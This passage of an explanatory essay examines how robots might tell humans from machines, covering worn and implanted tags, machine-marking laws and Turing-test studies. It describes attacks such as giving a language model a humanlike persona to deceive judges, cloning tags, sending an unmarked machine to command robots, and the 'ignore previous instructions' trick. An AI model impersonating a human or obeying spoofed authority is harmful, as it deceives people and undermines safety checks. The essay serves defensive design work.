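If the robot first reads the chip at 10 cm, it reaches the person about 0.06 s later, at full speed and before the brakes have come on. To stop within 10 cm, it could travel no faster than about 0.17 m/s. These figures assume that the person is standing still. If she is walking towards the robot at the same brisk pace, she covers another 3.4 m in the 2.1 s that it takes to stop, so it has to detect her from about 5.4 m away. A low warehouse robot would also hit her shins before its reader got near the chip in her upper arm.

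Engineers could try to extend the range of implanted tags. Battery-free labels on parcels can be read from several metres away because they use much higher radio frequencies, but body tissue absorbs those frequencies, so the labels work better on a jacket than under the skin. A battery would also help, but as with a pacemaker, a surgeon would have to replace it when it ran out. Few people would accept surgery for a tag when they could wear a vest that does the same job.

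Short range is less of a problem when a robot is checking someone's authority to give orders. The robot could refuse an order until the speaker held her arm against a reader, for which a range of 10 cm would be plenty. But copying matters here. VeriChip sent the same number to any suitable reader, without checking whether the reader was authorised. In 2006 the engineer Jonathan Westhues read the chip in a journalist's arm and built a device that played back its number. A reader couldn't distinguish the copy from the original. Many bank cards resist such copying by keeping a secret key and using it to answer a different challenge each time. A chip can do the same, and digital credentials rely on the same idea, but a correct answer from a chip still proves only that the chip is present.

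VeriChip's history doesn't suggest much demand for implanted tags. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it for medical use in October 2004. A nightclub in Barcelona offered it to regular customers as a way to pay for drinks, and a surveillance company in Ohio used it to control access to a secure room. By 2007 the manufacturer counted about 2,000 people worldwide with one, and it stopped selling the implant in 2010.

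The medical questions were never fully settled. When the agency cleared the chip, it listed possible risks including tissue reactions, movement of the capsule within the body, and incompatibility with MRI scanners. In 2007 the press reported on older experiments in which some mice and rats had developed tumours around implanted chips. That is a reason for caution, but rodents are a poor guide to this risk in people. Too few people had chips for anyone to have detected a small increase in a rare cancer. Vets have put similar chips into millions of pets, and reports of tumours at the site are very rare.

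Several American states have made it illegal to force anyone to have a chip implanted. Wisconsin has done so since 2006, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each day the violation continues. California's ban, which took effect in 2008, also covers coercion, so an employer there can't make a job or a promotion depend on the chip. Missouri's law applies only to employers. People in all three states can still choose to have a chip. In 2017 a Wisconsin company, Three Square Market, offered its staff implants that opened doors and paid for snacks, and dozens accepted. So a warehouse in one of these states could offer its workers chips, but it couldn't design its robots to assume that everybody had one.

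### A tag proves only that a tag is there

MSHA suggests that a mine check its system by hanging a tag from the roof, driving the machine at it and seeing whether the machine stops in time. The test works because the machine stops for a tag even when nobody is attached to it. The mannequin in the NIOSH laboratory had the same effect on the system as a miner would. Each response is a false alarm, though a harmless one that the testers wanted.

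The rescue at Deer Run Mine shows how much this can matter. The machine's tail had to move to release the pinned man, but the system kept it stopped because two of the people helping him were wearing their tags inside the stop zone. They took the tags off and threw them clear. A colleague, whose own tag was still on the other machine, then used the remote control to swing the tail away. The system had correctly detected people close by, but it couldn't detect that they wanted the machine to move. Removing the tags overrode it, but also left it with no evidence that anyone was there.

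Authority depends on the tag in the same way. To register as the operator at that mine, a miner double-clicks a button on the tag, then double-clicks again to confirm. Neither step checks who is pressing it. This is probably good enough in a mine, where everyone on the section is a colleague. But if a robot took orders from any registered tag in a building that a burglar might enter, the burglar could command it with a tag picked up from a desk.

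A robot that detects a tag should slow down, because a person is very likely carrying it. The robot learns very little from detecting no tag, so it still needs another way to check the path, such as a camera.

### Privacy, consent and closed workplaces

Safety tags also make it easier to watch the people who wear them. After the Indiana death, investigators used the system's records to establish where two miners' tags had been, second by second, and that somebody had taken the metal off the victim's tag at 10:41:54 p.m., before the inspectors arrived. An employer could use similar records to find out who takes long breaks or who spends time with a union organiser.

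Range makes this worse, because a tag has to be detectable from several metres away to protect its wearer, and at that distance a stranger with a suitable receiver might pick it up without the wearer noticing. Designers can reduce the problem by leaving out the wearer's name, which a robot doesn't need to keep clear of someone. A tag for protection could send a number that changes every few minutes, and the system could delete the positions at the end of the shift, though safety investigators would then lose some of their evidence. A tag that confers authority is harder to make anonymous, because its signal has to indicate at least what the wearer is allowed to order.

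A closed workplace can require people to wear tags, which answers much of the worry about missing ones. A mine or a fenced warehouse floor has few entrances, the people inside have agreed to work there, and the employer can turn away anybody without a tag. Workers can also hand the tag back at the end of a shift, which they couldn't do with an implant. Asking them to carry a small box to protect them from machines that have killed dozens of people seems fair, provided that the employer uses the records only for safety.

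Deer Run Mine was a closed workplace with trained staff, a foreman who knew what was going on and a legal duty to provide tags, and its operators still put their tags on the machines. The mine has since required them to wear the tag in plain view at about mid-chest, and a foreman must check each operator's tag at the start of the shift and again halfway through. Nobody can make these checks outside such workplaces. A delivery robot on a pavement will meet people who have never heard of its tags, and a town that made everyone carry one would heavily burden its residents so that a company's robots could use worse sensors.

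## Would it work better to tag the machines?

The company could instead mark its robots and have each one presume that anything unmarked is human. Passers-by wouldn't have to carry tags. A robot would also protect a toddler it met in a warehouse, whereas one that looked for human tags would overlook her because she had none. A transmitter is also more likely to stay on a machine than on a miner, because the manufacturer can bolt it on and nobody has to put up with wearing it.

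The presumption can't cover everything, because shelves and coat stands have no marks either, and a robot that treated every shelf as a person could hardly move. It would have to apply only to things that might be people, such as anything that moves by itself or is roughly the size of a person. The marks would help the robot tell people from other machines, but it would still rely on proxies to tell people from objects, and these could miss someone lying still under a tarpaulin.

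### Dilov, Walsh and Pasquale

The idea goes back at least to a Bulgarian novel, Lyuben Dilov's *The Path of Icarus* (1974), which adds a fourth law to Asimov's three, requiring a robot to identify itself as a robot in all circumstances. Kesarovski's reply, the Bulgarian story *Петият закон на роботиката* ("The Fifth Law of Robotics"), printed Dilov's law beneath Asimov's. The Bulgarian verb for "identify itself" is one that people use for showing their identity papers.

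Dilov wasn't entirely serious about the law. Erbschloe (2021), in *The Life and Work of Bulgarian SF Writer Lyuben Dilov*, writes that the novel's justifications for it are market forces and the embarrassment of flirting with an automated voice on the telephone. Belshaw, in *What can dreams of a communist robot utopia teach us*, quotes a more serious reading by Victor Petrov, who thinks Dilov's humans need to be sure that they are in charge and that no machine can lie to them. In the novel, designers have stopped making robots look human and often copy animals or insects instead. Such robots hardly need a tag, at least when the light is good enough to see their shape.

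In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), the computer scientist Walsh proposed a real law along these lines. Under it, designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent. Walsh chose the word "agent" so that the duty would also apply between machines. If you send a bot to negotiate the price of a car, it should be able to distinguish a person from the dealer's bot.

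The name comes from a British act of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh thought the act too restrictive but liked its principle that the public deserves a warning while a technology is new. For self-driving cars he suggested distinctive plates or a flashing magenta light, and a broadcast of the car's position, speed and autonomy. (In 2023 Mercedes-Benz got permission in California and Nevada to fit turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself.) The warning would help other drivers predict what the car will do. In fog, for instance, they could assume it had detected by radar that the road ahead was clear, so they wouldn't need to leave a larger gap in case it braked suddenly. He also pointed out that if these cars came to drive better than humans, people might want to know which cars had humans at the wheel, and marking the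 autonomous ones would show that too.

Frank Pasquale, a law professor, proposed four laws in his book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). In the interview *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (Selinger and Pasquale, 2021), he gave the second as a rule that robotic systems and AI "should not counterfeit humanity". This is a weaker duty than Dilov's. A driverless forklift that looks like a forklift and says nothing isn't imitating a human, so it satisfies Pasquale's rule. But if it has no mark, another robot might still have to presume that there is a person in the aisle. A robot can draw conclusions from a missing mark only if machines have a duty to declare themselves, as they do under Dilov's and Walsh's laws.

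Cannon (2020), in *What Robots Can Do*, objects that telling humans from machines won't prevent manipulation, because humans manipulate each other too. He would prefer better ways to find out what is trustworthy, whoever or whatever produced it, and he compares Pasquale's rule to racism. He is largely right about authority, but his objection doesn't apply to protection, which a person is owed whether or not anyone can trust them.

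### When the mark is missing

The two schemes fail in different directions.

| Scheme | What lacks its mark | Effect on protection | Effect on authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry tags | a person | the robot may treat the person as an object | the robot ignores a real person's order |
| Machines carry marks | a machine | the robot takes needless care around the machine | the robot may obey the machine as if it were a person |

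Tagging the machines clearly protects people better than tagging the people. A dead tag hides a miner from the cutting machine, but when a delivery robot's transmitter stops working, the robots around it slow down and keep their distance. Two robots with dead transmitters might meet in an aisle and each wait for the other to go first, but somebody will notice the blockage and fix it.

Tagging machines is worse than tagging humans for deciding whom a robot should obey, because robots would take an untagged machine for a human. If robots obeyed every untagged speaker, the easiest way to take over a warehouse would be to send in a machine with its tag removed.

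### Marks already in use

Most drones in the United States have to broadcast their identity. About once a second, the drone sends a Wi-Fi or Bluetooth message with its serial number or a temporary number, its position, height and speed, and the location of its control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the message, but only the authorities can match the number to an owner. The Federal Aviation Administration exempts some drones, including recreational ones under 250 g.

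A delivery robot could broadcast much the same message. A second robot would compare the position in the message with the objects its sensors had found, and label the nearest one a machine. But satellite positions can be wrong by several metres, so it could label a pedestrian walking beside the delivery robot instead. A plate or light on the machine's body avoids this problem because the mark and the machine appear in the same place in the camera image.

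The drone rule also doesn't require a signature, so someone with a cheap transmitter can announce a drone that isn't there. Some software on the web uses a mark that is much harder to fake:

1. The company that runs the software creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a known web address.
2. When the software requests a page, it uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the name of the site and the time at which the signature expires.
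3. The site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches the request.

Nobody can produce a matching signature for a new request without the private key. A thief who copied an old signature could at most replay it to the same site until it expired, whereas a copy of VeriChip's unchanging number worked indefinitely. In 2025, Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, promoted the method, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way. The signature shows which company's key the software used. A request without one may come from a person or from software that hasn't declared itself, so a site can't safely assume that a person sent it.

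### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the closest real law to Dilov's. Its duties have broadly applied since 2 August 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. A company that provides an AI system meant to deal directly with people must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The main exception, according to Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, is where the circumstances already make this obvious.

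The European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidelines on these duties on 20 July but postponed their formal adoption until every language version was ready. The guidelines aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. California has had a narrower law since 2019, which forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

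Article 50 does little for a robot trying to identify humans, because the duty is to inform people. Unlike Walsh's proposed law, it doesn't cover a meeting between two machines. The exception for obvious cases widens this gap. Shoppers can see that a white plastic humanoid with a screen for a face is a robot, so its maker may not have to tell them, but another robot's camera might still classify it as a person.

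A second duty in the same article could be more useful. Companies whose systems generate synthetic sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form. If the mark in a synthetic voice survived being played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, a robot could check spoken orders for the mark before obeying them.

### Dishonest and faulty machines

A marking law works on companies that have something to lose. A firm that sells thousands of robots in Europe will mark them because a regulator can fine it and take its products off the market, but a criminal who builds one robot to get past a warehouse's defences won't. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) recommends that every autonomous robot have a registered legal custodian, much as vehicles have registered owners. This would help the police investigate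 a crime committed with a registered robot, but it wouldn't help a warehouse robot that has to decide at once whether to obey an unmarked stranger.

A hijacked robot is a slightly easier case, because its mark may keep working. If the attacker controls only the robot's software and the transmitter is a separate sealed part, other robots will still recognise the hijacked robot as a machine. But the attacker can turn the mark off if the software produces it.

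The same design choice matters when a machine is merely faulty. In Kesarovski's story, a humanlike robot kills someone by hugging him, because it hasn't established for itself that it is a robot. The fifth law of the title is therefore that a robot must know it is a robot. A robot that has to introduce itself can fail in this way, but a number plate doesn't depend on what the machine's software would answer. Apple's assistant Siri showed a milder version of the robot's failure in 2015, when Walsh asked whether it was a computer and it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status.

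The most dangerous error is a machine's mark on a person. It would have the same effect as Devoure's lie that Bigman wasn't human. An attacker could cause it by clipping a stolen transmitter to somebody's belt, and a technician could cause it accidentally by pocketing a robot's transmitter during a repair. Signatures don't prevent this, because the transmitter is genuine. A robot should therefore be less careful around a marked object only if its other sensors also indicate that nobody is there.

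### Machines with people in or behind them

A correctly marked machine may still have a person in it, as with a driverless taxi or a wheelchair that steers itself. If other robots took the wheelchair's mark to mean "not human", they would treat its user as an object. The mark should mean only that a machine is present, and robots should still check for a person.

The humanoid that a technician steers from home needs a more detailed mark, because robots that ignored every order from a marked machine would also ignore the technician's. Walsh once made a similar mistake at a self-service checkout, where he guessed that an algorithm was classifying fruit and vegetables by colour and shape. A friend then pointed out a screen behind him where a human operator was doing it.

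Pasquale's fourth law would help here. As Cannon quotes it, robotic systems must always "indicate the identity of their human controllers". The humanoid could broadcast that its body is a machine and whose orders it is passing on, with the second part signed by the technician's own key. When her connection dropped, the humanoid would have to stop broadcasting the second part at once, or the software that took over would inherit her authority. Article 50 presumably matters then too, because people who had been talking to her would now be talking to an AI.

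### Which machines must carry the mark?

Walsh left it to lawyers to define an autonomous system, and for the time being included anything with some freedom to act independently. A self-driving car qualifies because it chooses its route, even though its passenger chooses the destination. A robot vacuum cleaner also qualifies, although people are unlikely to mistake it for a person.

Legislators who have tried to define robots more exactly have had trouble. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) examines two American bills about robots and national security. The Humanoid ROBOT Act, introduced in November 2025, defines a humanoid as a robot whose body simulates the human form, either with a head, torso, arms and legs or in any configuration that "resembles a human silhouette". Several companies now sell robots with two arms on a wheeled base, and a court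 would have to decide whether these count. The GUARD Act of 2026 covers robots that move on two or four jointed limbs, which excludes robots with wheels or six legs.

Neither bill is about marks, but a marking law that used the second definition would leave out machines that robots most need marked. A wheeled robot with a human-shaped upper body would go unmarked, even though it looks more like a person than a four-legged robot does when a counter or a stack of boxes hides its wheels. Defining the machines by their autonomy isn't easy either. The foundation complains that the international standard for robot vocabulary contains little guidance on how to assess autonomy.

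A marking law could avoid most of this by ignoring shape and intelligence and covering every machine that moves under its own power in places where robots work. Too broad a definition would do little harm, since an unnecessary transmitter on a vacuum cleaner costs its maker only a little money, provided that robots never take the mark as a sign that no person is there.

Such a law still wouldn't cover the phone in the jacket pocket, which doesn't move or decide anything. If the phone plays a recording of a real supervisor, the voice also carries no mark of synthetic speech, so a robot that presumed every unmarked voice was a person's would follow the recorded instructions for where to take the tote.

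## Can a robot find out by conversation?

A recording can't answer questions. If the robot asked the voice in the jacket pocket which tote it meant, a person could reply, while a recording would just keep playing. But a language model with a synthetic voice could reply too, and people who chat by text with both a real person and a well-instructed model often pick the model as the human. Some people can't answer, including babies and people who are unconscious or unable to speak. A robot therefore can't use conversation to settle whom to protect, and conversation is only weak evidence about whom to obey.

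### Turing's test and two variants

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine. Both try to pass as the human, and the machine wins if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which. *Who are you?* (2026) recounts that the witnesses in Turing's first version were a woman and a man pretending to be her, and that Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine replaced the man. The five minutes and the 70% that people sometimes quote as his pass mark come from a prediction he made about the year 2000. Many researchers now use a simpler two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human.

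A robot trying to tell whether a stranger is human has the same job as the interrogator in a Turing test. In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed the inverted Turing test, which puts a machine in that role. Others call this a reverse Turing test, and the most familiar kind is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use against bots. Watt wanted to know whether a machine attributes minds the way people do, so to pass, it must detect the programs that people can detect and be fooled by the ones that fool people. A robot's owner would want it to judge correctly even when people would be fooled.

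In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) added the displaced Turing test, in which a person judges a witness by reading the transcript of somebody else's interrogation and can't ask any questions. A robot would be in the same position if it overheard an order or found one in a message log.

### Asimov's "Evidence"

Asimov described the weakness of all these tests in his story "Evidence" (1946). Stephen Byerley, a lawyer, is running for mayor, and an opponent claims that he is a robot built to look human. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that Byerley could prove he was human by breaking one of the Three Laws, but that keeping them would prove nothing, because a thoroughly decent man also avoids hurting people, respects proper authority and looks after himself. Byerley later punches a heckler who dares him to, which seems to prove that he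 is human. Calvin then points out that a robot could have thrown the punch if the heckler was also a robot.

A little arithmetic makes the point general. Suppose that half the witnesses are human, that a human shows some behaviour with probability h, and that a machine shows it with probability m. The chance that a witness who shows it is human is then

h ÷ (h + m)

If h and m are equal, this comes to one half, so the judge learns nothing from the behaviour. Byerley's good conduct is worthless as evidence for this reason. A judge needs behaviour that humans and machines show at different rates, and whoever builds or instructs the machine has some control over m.

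The same formula works for a judge's verdicts. If h is the share of humans the judge calls human, and m is the share of machines the judge calls human, the formula gives the chance that a witness the judge calls human is one.

### Tests with human interrogators

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began running Turing tests with language models at UC San Diego in 2023. In their first experiment, interrogators judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of its games, compared with 66% for real humans.

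In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024), each interrogator had five minutes with one witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real humans 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and repeats people's phrases back to them, 22% of the time. With equal numbers of people and GPT-4 witnesses, a verdict of "human" would have been correct about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. When the researchers repeated the test with undergraduates, interrogators judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real humans 71%, so a verdict of "human" made it slightly less likely that the witness was human.

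In a two-party test, the interrogator can call every witness human. Jones and Bergen (2026; first released in 2025), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used Turing's arrangement, where the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. They analysed 1,023 games between students or between paid online participants, with a five-minute limit and a median of eight messages. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time.

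Those figures depend on the models' instructions. The successful versions were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When Jones and Bergen gave the same models only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. These lower figures should give a robot's owner little reassurance, because Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that making these models indistinguishable from people is "relatively easy", and an attacker would need to find suitable wording only once.

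Even with more time, interrogators couldn't reliably tell the language models from humans. In another experiment, Jones and Bergen made every game last 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%. ELIZA won only 17%, so the interrogators were paying attention.

A test in Finnish gave a similar result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that the Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder, so judges would identify the model more often than chance. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that using a less widely spoken language would make the model easier to identify.

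### Language models as judges

A robot would probably use a language model to do the judging. Rathi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's first experiment, half with human witnesses and half with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or ELIZA. They chose the sample so that the original interrogators' verdicts on the best GPT-4 witness split evenly. For each transcript, both models gave a verdict, a level of confidence and a reason. For the displaced test, 109 psychology students each read 50 of the same transcripts.

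The original interrogators had been right about 64.8% of the witnesses in the sample. The students were right 48.6% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%.

Both models recognised ELIZA as a machine every time, so they weren't answering at random. But GPT-4 called the best GPT-4 witness human 70.9% of the time and real people only 34.8% of the time. If that witness and real people had been equally common, then by the formula above, a witness that GPT-4 called human would have had about a one in three chance of being human. Rathi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate human writing may not make fine enough distinctions to tell its own output from the real thing.

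GPT-4's accuracy rose from 36.4% to 58% when it read 50 transcripts in succession and could look back at its earlier verdicts, though it wasn't told whether they were right. That is a clear improvement, but random guessing would get at least 29 of 50 right about one time in six.

The follow-up, *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, Cognitive Science Society, 2025), reached a different conclusion about human readers. The transcripts came from the undergraduate games in which GPT-4o had scored 77%. Fifty students from the same pool read 50 transcripts each, and GPT-4o judged the whole set. Interrogators were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. As a judge, GPT-4o was right 49% of the time.

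| Judge | Called real humans human | Called the best machine human | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading (2024) | 34.8% | 70.9% | 36.4% |
| Students, reading (2024) | 58.2% | 78% | 48.6% |
| Students, asking questions (2025) | 71% | 77% | 64% |
| Students, reading (2025) | 73% | 84% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, reading (2025) | 92% | 95% | 49% |

Reading a transcript seemed to be a handicap in 2024 but not in 2025, most likely because the two studies recruited different people. In the earlier study, the interrogators came from social media and the readers were psychology students, so the two groups may have had different ideas of how people and machines write. In the follow-up, everyone came from the same group of students over the same period, and readers agreed with the interrogators' verdicts 68% of the time, up from 55%. The later result suggests that asking the questions yourself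 helps less than the first study implied, though it may also mean that the interrogators didn't know what to ask.

The overall scores aren't quite comparable either. Half of the witnesses in the 2024 sample were machines, but in the follow-up 395 of the 616 games had a machine witness. Somebody who answered "machine" every time would have scored 64%, the same as the interrogators. This mix hurt GPT-4o's score badly because it called 81% of the witnesses human. If humans and machines counted equally, it would have scored about 58%, against 63% for the student readers, which is a smaller gap than in the published figures.

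Reversing GPT-4's verdicts would have made them right 63.6% of the time, but an engineer who relied on this correction would have had to discard it when GPT-4o arrived. GPT-4 had classified most real people as machines, whereas in the follow-up GPT-4o classified nearly everything as human, including most of the machines.

### Do the models of 2026 judge better?

Recent language models can tell humans from machines better than human interrogators did, at least on written text. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party games and asked which conversation in each pair was with a human. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 55% for the original human interrogators and 48% for the older GPT-4. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, scored highest,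 at 89%.

The improvement is smallest when the machine witness plays a human character, which is when a robot would need it most. Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of pairs when the witness had no persona, but in only 59% when the witness played the slangy young introvert. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%. The persona affected GPTZero much less, because GPTZero detects the statistical traces that language models leave in their choice of words and depends little on what the words mean. But it was right in only 59% of pairs with ELIZA, which isn't a language model and leaves different traces. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right in all of those pairs.

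There are two further reasons for caution. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the witnesses they judged and may have been trained on those witnesses' output. The test also gave the judge a human and a machine to compare, whereas a robot usually has to judge one speaker without a comparison. GPTZero was 77% accurate when it classified conversations one at a time.

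*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether judges fail because the text contains no difference to find, as with Byerley's good conduct, or because they miss a difference that is there. Humans and language models wrote short answers about stories involving deception or irony. Judges saw one answer of each kind and were asked to find either the model's or the human's. On a sensitivity score where 0 means guessing, people scored 1.36 when looking for GPT-4's answer and 1.10 when looking for the human's. With GPT-5's answers, their scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27, while GPT-5 as the judge scored about 2 on both tasks. When GPT-4 judged GPT-4's answers against humans', it tended to choose the longer answer, usually its own, whichever one it was asked to find.

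A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could still identify the source of 92.5% of the pairs with GPT-5. So the human judges were missing much of the difference in the text. But a robot that listens to speech would lose some of these clues, because speech has no typing errors and the robot's own speech-recognition software adds the punctuation to the transcript.

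Machine judges have so far done worse in spoken tests. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine speech-processing models averaged 45% accuracy at telling human speakers from machines. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, compared with 73% for people. Several of the models called most dialogues human. AI examiners also tended to answer "human" in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where people and AI systems judged one another, and they were right only 47% of the time. The models in these experiments aren't the strongest of 2026, and a better one might well close the gap. For now, the good results come from written text, but a warehouse robot will mostly receive spoken orders.

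### The humans who fail

Real people often fail these tests, and each failure counts here as a miss. In the two-party tests, interrogators mistook about one in three real humans for machines (29% in the experiment with undergraduates). When the real person was paired with GPT-4.5 using its persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in nearly three out of four games. They picked even ELIZA over the real person in 23% of the five-minute games.

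People were mistaken for programs in conversation long before language models existed. In November 1991 the Computer Museum in Boston held the first contest for the Loebner Prize, a competition for programs that could pass as human. Ten judges each chatted with six programs and two people, each limited to one topic. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), written by one of the contest's referees, reports that three judges classed Cynthia Clay, who answered questions about Shakespeare, as a computer. At least one of them thought that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. (The contest's organiser, Robert Epstein, and an account from the Computer History Museum say that two judges classed her as a computer.) The judges ranked the other person, who talked about women's clothing, the most human of all.

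Clay's expertise counted against her because the judge compared her with an idea of what people are like. Jones and Bergen use the same point to explain how a machine can seem more human than a real person, which happens when it fits the interrogator's expectations better. In their games, verdicts were among the most accurate when interrogators chose a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something. This reasoning works well on average but is unfair to people who know a lot.

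Style misleads judges as well. One student in the follow-up by Rathi and colleagues was completely confident that a human witness was a machine, and complained that nobody would bring chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party for friends. Another was just as confident that GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write informally and make spelling mistakes, was human because it used texting abbreviations such as "hbu". Judges in this study often gave perfect grammar, formality and excessive politeness as reasons for calling a witness a machine.

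People who write casually can also be mistaken for machines. In the 2024 study, many readers said they first looked for formal language and correct grammar as signs of a machine, but later became suspicious of slang and excessive informality. Whether a person passes as human could therefore depend on which style the reader distrusts.

Judges' explanations don't help much in correcting their mistakes. *HAL* (2026), which describes a way of training models to converse more like people, calls the judges' explanations in data from Jones and Bergen's games "very frequently incorrect". Some of those judges wrote only that they could tell.

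These experiments don't show which kinds of people fail most often. Jones and Bergen found that an interrogator's age or knowledge of language models made no consistent difference, but that finding is about the judges, not the people being judged. The cues suggest that people who write very correctly, answer tersely or learned the language from textbooks would have more trouble than most. If so, the same people would be misjudged repeatedly, as Clay was.

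### People who cannot take the test

All of the human witnesses in these experiments could at least read, type and follow a conversation. A robot will meet people who can't:

- Infants can't yet use language, and a toddler may have only a few words.
- Unconscious people can't respond to anything, and someone in a deep sleep may not either.
- People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may know exactly what they want to say and be unable to find the words, or may not understand the question.
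- Non-speaking people, including some autistic people and some people with motor neurone disease, may understand everything and communicate by typing, signing or pointing, which a robot that only listens will miss.
- Speakers of another language can converse perfectly well with someone else, but may hear the robot's question as noise.

A deaf person with her back to the robot, or anyone beside a loud machine, is temporarily in the same position. Shieber quotes a relevant joke by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. Psychiatrists had failed to tell transcripts of paranoid patients from those of PARRY, a program that simulated one, partly because both the patients and the program gave answers that had little to do with the questions. Weizenbaum replied with a supposed model of an autistic child who doesn't respond at all, which he said could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The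 joke is crude about autism, but it correctly shows that a silent person and an unplugged machine produce the same transcript.

A robot that protected only those who answered its questions would endanger infants, unconscious people and many disabled people, which is reason enough not to make conversation a condition of protection.

Conversation also takes too long. At a brisk walking pace of 1.6 m/s, a robot covers 480 m during a standard five-minute test. Even one question and answer might take five seconds, or 8 m. If the robot stops before asking, the person is safe because it stopped, and the robot can use the answer only to decide whether to move on. One real human in three fails the better tests, so the robot shouldn't move on because an answer sounded mechanical.

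A robot can still use speech to find people, as long as it doesn't take silence to mean that nobody is there. A rescue robot might call into a collapsed building and go towards any voice that replied. Sometimes the voice would turn out to be a radio, and the robot would lose a few minutes. If nobody replied, the robot should search just as carefully, because a survivor may be unconscious. Calvin's test of Byerley was one-sided in the same way, because only a broken law would have been informative.

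### Can conversation still decide whom to obey?

Conversation works better as a test when someone gives the robot a spoken order, because a person who does so can usually answer a question about it and has time to, and a wrong rejection does little harm. A question also exposes simple recordings and machines that don't pretend to be human. Jones and Bergen note that a model with no instructions would fail a Turing test by admitting that it was an AI. In 19% of the games, interrogators asked outright whether they were talking to a human, and a robot might as well do the same. It would learn something if the speaker denied being human, but very little if the speaker claimed to be.

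The interrogators who did best against machines pretending to be human said something bizarre or used a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. These tactics may not have caused the better results, because the interrogators who used them may have been more skilful. The tactics are also old. The programmer whose entry won in 1991 said he would have unmasked it by typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the contest's rule against "trickery or guile" didn't allow this. If a robot replied with gibberish to a supervisor who had asked for a tote, the supervisor might reasonably conclude that the robot was broken.

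Any tactic that works will probably stop working as models are trained to get around it. *HAL* uses the same 557 games as the benchmark by Hager and colleagues. Language models compare the human and machine conversations and list what distinguishes them, so that a model can be trained to show more of the human features. Hager and colleagues did not publish their detailed analysis of the judges' errors, partly because developers might tune their systems to it. A robot in service for ten years would often need new questions.

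Repeating the test helps an attacker more than a wrongly rejected human. Suppose the test rejects one human in three and accepts half of the machines. An attacker whose machine gets three independent attempts has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting in. If a human supervisor's rejections were also independent, she would fail all three attempts only one time in 27. But they probably aren't independent, because she talks in much the same way each time. A robot that rejects her on Monday for sounding like a machine may well do so again on Tuesday.

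Even a perfect test for humans would let a burglar through, so the robot would also have to find out whether this person may give this order. It could ask about things that only colleagues would know. Jones and Bergen suspect that their students outperformed the online participants partly because they could ask one another about local slang and places to have lunch. Yet most students picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student. The researchers had given the models some of this local knowledge, including the current psychology courses, and an attacker could give a model a staff rota. *Who are you?* also describes newer systems that imitate particular individuals. A question with a secret answer would be more secure, but the answer would then be a password, which would work equally well with a robot that couldn't converse.

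A robot could reasonably act on conversation alone when a false order would do little harm, such as an order to fetch a tote from the next aisle. But it shouldn't unlock a loading door just because the voice outside sounds human. It could also ask a question to check that it understood the order, which is worth doing whoever is speaking.

A robot should not refuse an order because the voice sounds artificial. A supervisor who has lost her speech may type her orders and have a device speak them. The orders carry her full authority, though the voice is synthetic and, under the European rules, might carry a machine-readable mark identifying it as such. A robot that rejected every marked voice would prevent her from doing her job. She needs a way to prove her authority that doesn't depend on how she talks, such as a secret key in the device that signs each order she sends.

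## How can someone at a distance prove to a machine that they are human?

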